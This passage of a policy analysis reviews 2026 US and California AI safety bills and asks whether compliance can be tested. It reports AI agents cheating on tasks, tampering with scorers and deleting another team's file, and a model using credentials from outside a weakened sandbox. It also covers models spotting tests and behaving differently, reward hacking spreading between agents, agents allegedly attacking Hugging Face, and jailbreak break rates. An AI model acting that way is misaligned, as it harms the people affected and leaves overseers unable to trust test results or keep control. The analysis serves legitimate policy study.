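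It is also unclear whether the bill applies to the research model behind most of the intrusion. The bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, and OpenAI sells access to many models but never sold access to that one. A company that only publishes model weights may not be covered either, which is understandable because it could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

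Two advocacy groups welcomed the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. But OpenAI could already have stopped its agents in June and decided not to. The power to order a shutdown might help in such a case if the government heard about it in time, though a 15-day reporting period makes that less likely. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would let the government issue subpoenas, which would at least help investigators afterwards.

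The bill would also address deliberate misuse by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they or the government identified as posing a risk of a covered incident or of breaking the law. Anthropic took this kind of action against the Chinese hackers in 2025.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they were considering a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to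 Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

This is close to what SB 1047 would have required of developers in California. The developer's own conduct would trigger the demand for proof, and a judgment that a model was unsafe would trigger the power to block it, so neither would require an attack first. A general duty of care could cover all three test cases, but according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Cruz described the talks as concerning catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those threats, it would apply to help with weapons but not to either cyberattack, one of which is the only test case that resembles what happened that summer.

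The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the override covered more risks than the federal duty did, the public could have less protection than before.

Under a duty to prevent "known" risks, the word in Reuters' headline, a company that had not looked for dangerous behaviour could claim not to know of any. This matters more for misalignment than for jailbreaks, because it is widely known that people jailbreak models, but the first sign that a new agent ignores its limits may come from an internal test.

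### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

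The second difference is larger than it looks because the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act first and the developer go to court later, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before anything stops. Delay would do the most damage in the undirected attack, where an agent might be breaking into more systems every hour. Judges can issue emergency orders within a day, but the government would need evidence, most of which the developer would hold.

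There is a case for requiring a judge's approval before the government suspends a model. In June, Anthropic lost the use of two models for more than two weeks after an order that no judge had approved. A judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure. This protection matters more in jailbreak cases, where officials can exaggerate a flaw that many models share, than when an agent is actively attacking someone. Congress could allow a short suspension without a court order and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

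The argument over licences is similar. If a developer can hire any evaluator, it may choose a lenient one, and the government would have no licence to revoke. But the FRONTIER Act's stronger assessments cannot begin until the government has written its rules and licensed at least one assessor, and companies then have up to a year to hire one.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement, the strictest American rule, three months earlier, and the draft's wording could have overridden it before it took effect.

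### The two Democratic proposals of 7 October

Most of these bills concern developers' obligations to the government. On 7 October, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes both.

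The House draft is the only 2026 proposal that depends entirely on harm to a victim. It would complement the FRONTIER Act, under which the families in the test cases would receive nothing. How much it would help them depends on which obstacle it removes. Making carelessness easier to prove would help most in the undirected attack, where nobody may be able to explain what the model did. In the two misuse cases, the families would also need a rule that stops the developer from arguing that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

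Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over defects. That would settle whether software is a product, but juries would still have to decide whether a model is defective if a determined criminal can jailbreak it.

The Senate framework instead aims to prevent catastrophe. Its reach would depend on how Congress defined catastrophic risk. If Congress copied California's definition, the law could again exclude a cyberattack that a criminal closely supervised.

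### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | What triggers government action | Type of trigger | Scenario it fits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Capability, measured by computing power | Both | Introduced September 2025, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | For reports, loss of control, deception, stolen weights or catastrophic harm; for emergency orders, an imminent catastrophic risk | Conduct or harm for reports, mainly capability for orders | Both, though reports favour misalignment | Introduced July 2026, not law |
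| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Conduct, and in one category harm | Misalignment, with wording that may include jailbreaks | Introduced July 2026, not law |
| Senate duty of care | Lack of reasonable precautions, or a model judged unsafe | Developer's conduct, and capability | Mainly misuse if limited to biological and nuclear threats | Apparently not introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Proof to a court of imminent catastrophic risk | Mainly capability | Both, but slow for an attack in progress | Draft, which Anthropic promised to revise |
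| House liability draft | A victim's lawsuit | Harm | Misalignment, unless it also deals with attackers' crimes | Draft |
| Senate Democratic framework | Catastrophic risk | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Framework |

For a few days in September 2026, an AI safety law seemed close. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold described renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go, though it remained the most likely route to a law that year. On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan group in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

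President Trump's opposition to regulation was a large obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he remained opposed. In November he said he did not mind guardrails that kept the United States from falling far behind China, but Bloomberg then reported him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Competition for time was another obstacle. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

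None of these proposals had become law by 6 December. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Unless Congress overrides them first, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January.

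## Whether compliance can be tested for each scenario

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to assess their models and do what they have promised, but a state can enforce these duties only if someone can tell whether the developer met them. In all three test cases, that depends partly on what the model can do. In the two misuse cases, it also depends on how easily a person can get past the safeguards, and in the undirected attack, on whether the model would attack without being asked. Researchers can measure abilities and safeguards fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting unprompted behaviour.

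### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of weapon-related uplift, which took place in a real laboratory. The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus that scientists use in gene therapy.

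The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, which was not a significant difference.

The AI group did better, however, at four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

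A developer that cited this trial as proof that models don't help would be overstating the result, because so few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

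The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations, so the participants had roughly the access a successful jailbreaker would have. The trial did not measure how hard it is to get that access.

The results are a poor guide to later models. Most participants could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do, and by June 2026 OpenAI judged biological threats to be more serious than it had before. Researchers could repeat the trial with current models, but the first one took about eight months from its first session to publication, and a developer may replace its leading model sooner than that.

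### From uplift to the words of the statute

Whether the models in the trial gave "expert-level" help depends on the measure. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology. In the laboratory, they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A direct test would need another group of novices advised by a human expert, which this trial did not have.

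A ratio such as 1.4 also bears on "material contribution". If the more precise estimate of 1.42 is right, then for every 142 people who succeed with a model's help, about 100 would have succeeded without it. The model made the difference for the other 42, which is

(1.42 − 1) / 1.42 ≈ 30 percent.

A victim who had to prove that the model probably made the difference would need a ratio above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required families who blamed a drug for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. At 2.62, the top of the trial's range, the share would be about 62 percent and the victim would meet that test.

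The state has an easier task under SB 53 because the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that a model might contribute to, so the state does not have to trace a past attack to the model. The state could also argue that a 30 percent share is a material contribution even though it is less than half. No court has decided what share is enough.

The trial's comparison group had websites and videos but no AI, which makes it a good fit for SB 53's exclusion for public information. A trial that compared a new model with an older one would measure something irrelevant under SB 53. But the exclusion depends on what information the model gave, and the trial measured only whether people succeeded. A model that points a beginner to the right page of a public manual may be very useful without providing any information that isn't already public. The state would therefore need the conversations as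 well as the success rates to show that the exclusion doesn't apply.

### Hacking ability and resistance to jailbreaks

Hacking is easier to test than biology because the whole attack happens on computers. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

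Those results are good evidence that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unsupervised, which matters for the conduct clause in the state laws. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The target was a company network rather than a power grid, so a prosecutor would still have to connect the ability to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The institute had also switched off the safeguards and told the models to attack, so the test did not show whether a criminal could use this ability through the public version, or whether the models would attack unprompted.

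Gray Swan, a private company, publishes recent figures on safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often a jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons and, separately, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The results for three models released in November 2026 were as follows.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
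|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A rate of 2.9 percent per attempt sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts would be

1 − 0.971^24 ≈ 51 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors its users might close the account long before the twenty-fourth attempt. The per-attempt rate therefore measures the model's refusals but not this monitoring, which may matter more. A successful jailbreak also does not mean that the model's answer would have worked in a laboratory.

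Skill seems to matter too. According to figures from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which about 2.8 percent succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. A developer could argue from this that its safeguards stop most people, while the state could reply that a terrorist group needs only one capable member.

None of the three state laws sets a maximum break rate, so even a precise measurement would not show a violation unless the company had promised a lower rate in its own framework. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Scientists can trust the figures more as a result, but a company facing a penalty would want to examine the questions.

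### Testing for misalignment

The nearest equivalent for misalignment is Gray Swan's cheating rate, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs.

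Anthropic's test counts different conduct. In November 2026 it put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether the model would use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reports that the model did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Using outside credentials or files is closer to "evading control" in the state laws than deleting a colleague's file is. Because of this difference in conduct, models can't be ranked by comparing a figure from one test with a figure from the other.

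Neither rate measures the chance of a catastrophe, which would be far rarer than cheating. If a developer runs an agent 10,000 times and sees no attack, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about

3 / 10,000 = 0.03 percent.

If customers run the agent a million times a day, that limit still allows up to 300 attacks a day. The developer could honestly report a perfect result that does not rule out the undirected attack.

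Models often suspect that they are being tested. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96 percent of cases. A test is useful as legal proof only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and made the engine run cleaner. Someone at Volkswagen had arranged this, so prosecutors could prove fraud. A model may learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, and its developer could then publish misleading results in good faith. SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that accurately reports what it saw has not made a false statement.

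Bad results are open to doubt for the same reason. A model that treats its environment as simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid, as Mythos 5 did in the summer when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that models can also cheat on evaluations, so a high score may not reflect real ability.

Testing agents one at a time can miss cheating that spreads between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,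 compared with 2 percent of the others.

This concern is realistic because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shared their discoveries on a message board. A company could promise to test its model for cheating, measure a low rate in agents working alone, and then release the model for customers to run in teams, without breaking its promise under SB 53.

Like tests for misalignment, jailbreak tests can miss a problem, so failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. But testers can copy what real attackers do, and a jailbreak that works in a test usually works outside it. Testing for misalignment is harder because nobody knows which circumstances would trigger misaligned behaviour.

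### The Midas Project's accusations

SB 53 avoids many of these difficulties because the state doesn't have to measure the danger to check whether a company followed its own framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework.

In February 2026 the Midas Project objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI answered that its framework required them only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown such autonomy. Fortune reported that the company also conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed that it was, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove the model lacked autonomy. Fortune also reported that an earlier,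 less advanced model already led autonomy benchmarks. If a court resolved such ambiguities in the company's favour, developers could easily defend themselves by drafting their frameworks vaguely.

The September accusation concerned misalignment more directly. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the new law's requirements. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

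OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published assessments under the older framework, including one that gave GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. The public therefore had an official assessment of the danger from the directed attack, but no assessment labeled as covering loss of control for the undirected one.

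OpenAI's reply leaves it with a problem whether or not it assessed loss of control. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework. Its best answer would be that its reports on each model contain the substance of the assessment under other headings, in which case the dispute is about labels. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations, and three could cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

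The missing tiers were easy to spot because anyone could compare two public documents. If OpenAI had published a tier based on a careless test, that would have been harder for an outsider to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It adds that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy.

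### What the attorney general could find out

Unlike the Midas Project, the attorney general can demand documents. Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September in the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld details of other incidents. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

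The statutes in the complaint's title are California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which suit the evidence better than SB 53 does. A claim that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring depends on what the company said and did, and a nuisance claim depends on whether its tests endangered the public. Neither claim requires an estimate of how likely the agents were to cause a catastrophe. The allegations remain unproven.

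The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count may fit the ordinary sense of the words, but under Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, the number might well be zero. SB 53 does not say which meaning applies.

### Terms without agreed measures

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, questions whether compliance could be tested under a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan argues that there is no accepted measure of loss of control, and no agreed way to evaluate even a model's ability to help with weapons. OpenAI's proposal would have a federal agency develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. Khan fears that a neutral law that relies on industry benchmarks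 would in effect be industry's own regime. Khan wants the agency to publish the methods and have the final say over them, with independent experts validating them.

Khan also notes that legal definitions can take years to write. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the government had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

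The objection is weaker against SB 53 than against a law that sets a safety standard, because California can check whether a company ran a promised test without deciding whether the test was good. But for the same reason, a company can comply by promising tests it expects its models to pass, and Illinois's audits will not change this.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to putting SB 53 into practice, is more hopeful. It treats the lack of evidence as the reason for the law. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, and waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they know while the state learns. On this view, much depends on decisions that officials have yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. The report concedes that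 California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

It also describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which is hard to reconcile with ARI's criticism. The state can investigate, but nobody routinely inspects companies, and the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas suggests that investigating after the fact is slow. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

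California signed two laws in 2026 that deal with outside assessors, but neither makes a developer hire one. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers. If someone later sues the developer, a court may consider the verifiers' findings but need not accept them. The state must set the criteria for approving verifiers by May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubts that laws of this kind can keep up with the technology.

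On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to turn most of these into law.

If it does, Khan's objection will apply in full, because a state that sets standards has to decide what to measure. For misuse, it could start with break rates and trials like that of Hong and colleagues, though it would have to update both often. For misalignment, a maximum rate of bad behaviour would mean little while models can detect a test. Inspecting the precautions around the model would be more reliable, because an inspector can check whether a sandbox is connected to the internet, whether anyone reads the alerts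 and how quickly staff can stop a run, even if the model detects the inspection.
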